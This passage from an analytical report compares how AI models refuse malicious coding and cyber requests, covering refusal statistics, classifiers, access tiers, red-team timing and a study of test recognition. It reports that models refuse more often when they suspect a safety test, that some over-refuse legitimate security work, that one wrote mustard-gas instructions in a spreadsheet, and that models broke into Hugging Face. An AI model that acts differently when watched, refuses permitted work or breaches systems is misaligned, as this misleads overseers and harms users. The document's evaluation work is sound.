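Anthropic found a similar gap outside coding. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* (2026) reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer's graphical interface, it gave harmful help that it rarely or never gave in text conversations. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective for graphical interface use.

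The Claude Code test has legitimate tasks as well as malicious ones. A web page of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, titled *Claude Code*, gives these results:

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a "FileTool reminder" | 80.94% | 97.47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, without it | 96.72% | 92.75% |

Mythos Preview refused more of the malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 but completed fewer of the others. Adding the two rates and subtracting 1, as CyberDualEval does for refusal quality, gives 0.89 for Mythos Preview and 0.78 for Sonnet 4.6. The two models ran under different conditions, though. Judging by its name, the reminder is an added instruction that appears when the agent reads a file, which could greatly affect results on requests that start from existing code. Some uncompleted tasks may also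 have been failures of skill rather than refusals.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with dual-use and benign security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. These opposite results look more like shifts in overall caution than a better ability to tell malicious requests from legitimate ones. The card's executive summary ranks the models on malicious requests as a whole and gives no separate results for requests framed as fiction or made as repeated repairs.

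Anthropic ran the Opus 5.5 test without its production safeguards. The product behaves very differently with them, and refused nearly half of the requests to analyse code in CyberDualEval. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. A user who asks Opus 5.5 to repair an exploit may therefore get a refusal or an answer from Opus 4.8.

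The same model was the most permissive in Anthropic's comparison and part of one of the strictest products in CyberDualEval. Anthropic says it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. That wider margin probably explains many of the refused analyses.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better, in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, with the safety instructions used in the claude.ai chat product than without them. Developers who build their own coding tools on Claude may not include those instructions, so their users could see different refusal rates.

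### How the safeguards fit together

A test of the model alone leaves out classifiers, monitoring across conversations and checks on who the user is. OpenAI's November 2026 overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, likewise describes a combination of model alignment, isolated environments, blocking and monitoring.

These safeguards use different information. The model's response is based on the conversation, monitoring can connect conversations and accounts, and verified access adds facts about the user that no message can prove. Anthropic's newest classifier also checks a coding agent's actions before they run.

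OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher risk. Under this boundary, the model refuses most dual-use requests it would normally answer. Two people could therefore send Astra the same prompt and get different answers because of their accounts' histories, and a researcher with a new account would measure only one of the two boundaries.

A classifier adds more protection to a model when the two make different mistakes. Suppose a model fails to refuse 8.5% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 0.85% of harmful requests get past both. If the classifier misses every request that the model fails to refuse, 8.5% get through and the classifier adds nothing. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers to make shared errors less likely. Repair requests could be hard for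 both to catch, because a harmless-looking error message may mislead the model and the classifier for the same reason.

Testing only the finished product also has problems. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because classifiers screened their prompts, and the product refused some and sent others to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld private prompts because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. A developer can avoid both problems by testing the model and the product on the same requests and publishing both results.

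### Measures used by outside testers

Companies and public institutes also test models, though often for something other than refusal. The GPT-6 Astra card includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of how well an overseer could follow the model's reasoning. In 93% of samples, Astra obeyed a restriction on what its written reasoning could contain, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters for monitoring because one of OpenAI's monitors reads that reasoning, but it does not measure how often Astra refuses. The institute did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors.

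A test of safeguards can measure how long skilled testers need to find a failure. This differs from a refusal rate because the testers choose what to try next and can learn from each refusal. Two products might each refuse 99% of a fixed set of prompts, but one product's failures might be unrelated accidents, while the other's might all come from a general weakness. An expert who found that weakness could exploit it repeatedly, for almost any request.

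A report of how long experts spent testing a model has to state what counts as a failure, because a single harmful answer is much easier to find than a method that works across many tasks. OpenAI prioritizes attacks that people could reuse broadly, but also records narrower failures if they enable an important step toward severe harm. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by severity and reports no evidence of a critical one for Opus 5.5, but that does not show how many less severe ones its testers found.

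The time also needs a margin of error. Suppose testers spend 120 hours in total and find nothing. If their chance of success is the same in every hour, the lower 95% bound on the average time to a failure is

120 / −ln(0.05) ≈ 40 hours.

The real uncertainty is larger, because testers improve with practice and a different team might start with a better idea. Once someone publishes a working method, the next person may need only minutes to use it.

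The time experts need to find a general weakness is most useful for judging how well a product would withstand a determined attacker. It is less useful for judging how the model responds to someone who pastes in malicious code and asks why it crashes. A developer could double that time without changing how often the model agrees to such a repair, so both need to be measured.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A model also scores higher for answering harmless requests. The index covers safety in general, so it is less informative about coding than a test made up only of requests for programs.

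### Refusal or access control for dual-use work

When a request could help either a defender or an attacker, developers disagree more about whether to rely mainly on refusal or on access control than about whether to use both. OpenAI has put more effort into Astra's own refusals, while Anthropic released Opus 5.5 as a fairly permissive model behind strict filters.

Trained refusal has the advantage of going wherever the model goes. If a filter fails, or someone runs the model without one, the model may still decline. Its disadvantage is that a developer can't easily switch it off for a trusted user. OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, shows the difficulty. It has a Blue tier, which gives approved defenders access to general models, and a Red tier with models trained for security work. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* gives OpenAI's own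 results on requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

Approval for Daybreak Blue made almost no difference to how many of these requests were completed. Most of the increase came with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to refuse less. Some of that increase may reflect greater skill, since the figures count completed requests rather than refusals. Still, the results suggest that verifying users achieves little if the model has learned to refuse or if the approved tier keeps the same restrictions.

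Approval made a much bigger difference for more routine defensive work. OpenAI reports that Daybreak Blue raised the completion rate for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities to 100% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. It would be sensible to give approved defenders this help by default and reserve help with exploit development for a smaller group.

Filters are easier to adjust because a developer can lift them for some customers without retraining the model. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*, from November 2026, describes two Anthropic models with the same architecture but different restrictions. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that pass Anthropic's verification. Google also requires separate access for its most capable security configurations, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

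Supporters of strict filters can argue that the alternative might be no public release at all. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* accepts some false alarms from Fable 5's classifiers for this reason, since users without Fable would have to use a weaker Opus model for all their work. This argument is good for an ordinary programmer, whom the filter rarely stops, but weaker for a security specialist, whose main task the filter may block.

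Better filters can block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 has about 55% fewer unneeded safety blocks than its predecessor, though the company itself judged which blocks were unneeded. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's, partly because they allow the analysis of source code but not the search for flaws in compiled programs. This rule makes some sense because defenders usually have the source code of their own software. But anyone can download open-source code, and malware analysts often have only the compiled program.

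Access control also has weaknesses. OpenAI lists compromised accounts and use outside an approved purpose among its threats, so approval can't replace monitoring. Reducing refusals removes a restraint on the model's own actions. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced cyber refusals, although this alone doesn't show that stronger refusals would have stopped them. Stricter limits on suspicious accounts could also block defenders, as the providers' filters did at Hugging Face.

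OpenAI announced another security model in November 2026. The announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Such a model could help develop an exploit for one system but decline to attack another. This suits security work better than refusing a technique altogether, but a user could state a false scope, so the approach would still depend on vetting users.

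Access control should be the main safeguard for exploits and similar dual-use work, because the same code can be appropriate for one user and not for another. Trained refusal makes more sense as the main safeguard against plainly criminal tools such as ransomware, because very few users have a legitimate reason to want them repaired.

### When a model recognises a test

All these results apply to real use only if models behave there as they do in tests. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often because it expects someone to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned behaviour that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The same problem could affect tests of refusal.

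Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied this in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning. They used FORTRESS, a general safety test set, and chose the 55 harmful prompts that most often led the model to mention a test. They collected 500 responses to each prompt. Another model then labelled whether the reasoning mentioned a test and, if so, whether it described a test of ability (such as following instructions) or of safety (such as willingness to refuse).

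| Test mentioned in the reasoning | Responses | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| Of ability | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| Of safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Of both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| Unspecified | 1,103 | 77.2% |

About a third of the responses mentioned a test, and the model refused in roughly 62% of those. If mentioning a test caused the whole difference in refusal rates between these responses and the rest, and the model never mentioned one in real use, its overall refusal rate would be about 9 percentage points lower there.

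But the prompts could also explain the gap between responses that mentioned a safety test and those that didn't, because a blatantly harmful prompt may both look like a test and be easy to refuse. Giving each prompt equal weight narrows the gap from 45 points to 35, so differences between prompts probably explain some of it.

Zhuang and Aranguri therefore also ran an experiment on 52 of the prompts. For each, they took a response whose reasoning had not mentioned a test, replaced one sentence with a statement about being tested, and had the model continue 50 times. They tried 11 such statements. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 percentage points between the two they highlight, one about a test of following complex instructions and the other about a test of the ability to refuse.

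The paper contradicts itself about the direction of this effect. Its abstract and discussion associate statements about ability with fewer refusals, but a passage in the results associates them with less compliance. The passage may have confused compliance with refusal, since the chart of differences in refusal rates agrees with the abstract. Either way, the experiment compared different statements about tests with each other, so it shows that the kind of test a model thinks it is in can affect refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge that it doesn't show how much more often the model refuses in a test than in real use.

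The results provide little direct evidence about deployed coding models. The prompts were not coding requests. Zhuang and Aranguri chose them because they produced so much recognition, so the usual share is probably far below a third. The inserted statements had broadly similar effects in a second open-weight model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, but neither model ran behind a commercial product's filters or inside a coding agent.

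They do point to a possible error in experiments on repair requests. A plain request for malware may look like a safety test, while a broken program with an error message may look like ordinary debugging. Suppose a model suspects a safety test in 30% of plain requests and 5% of repair requests, and its refusal rates with and without that suspicion match those in the table. It would refuse about 48% of the plain requests and 37% of the repair requests. Researchers would measure an 11-point drop even if the model refused both equally often in real use.

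Researchers could check whether a model recognises a test by labelling mentions of testing in its reasoning and comparing how often they occur in each condition. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and many commercial products show only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. Developers can check this better because they can read the full reasoning and compare it with reasoning from real conversations.
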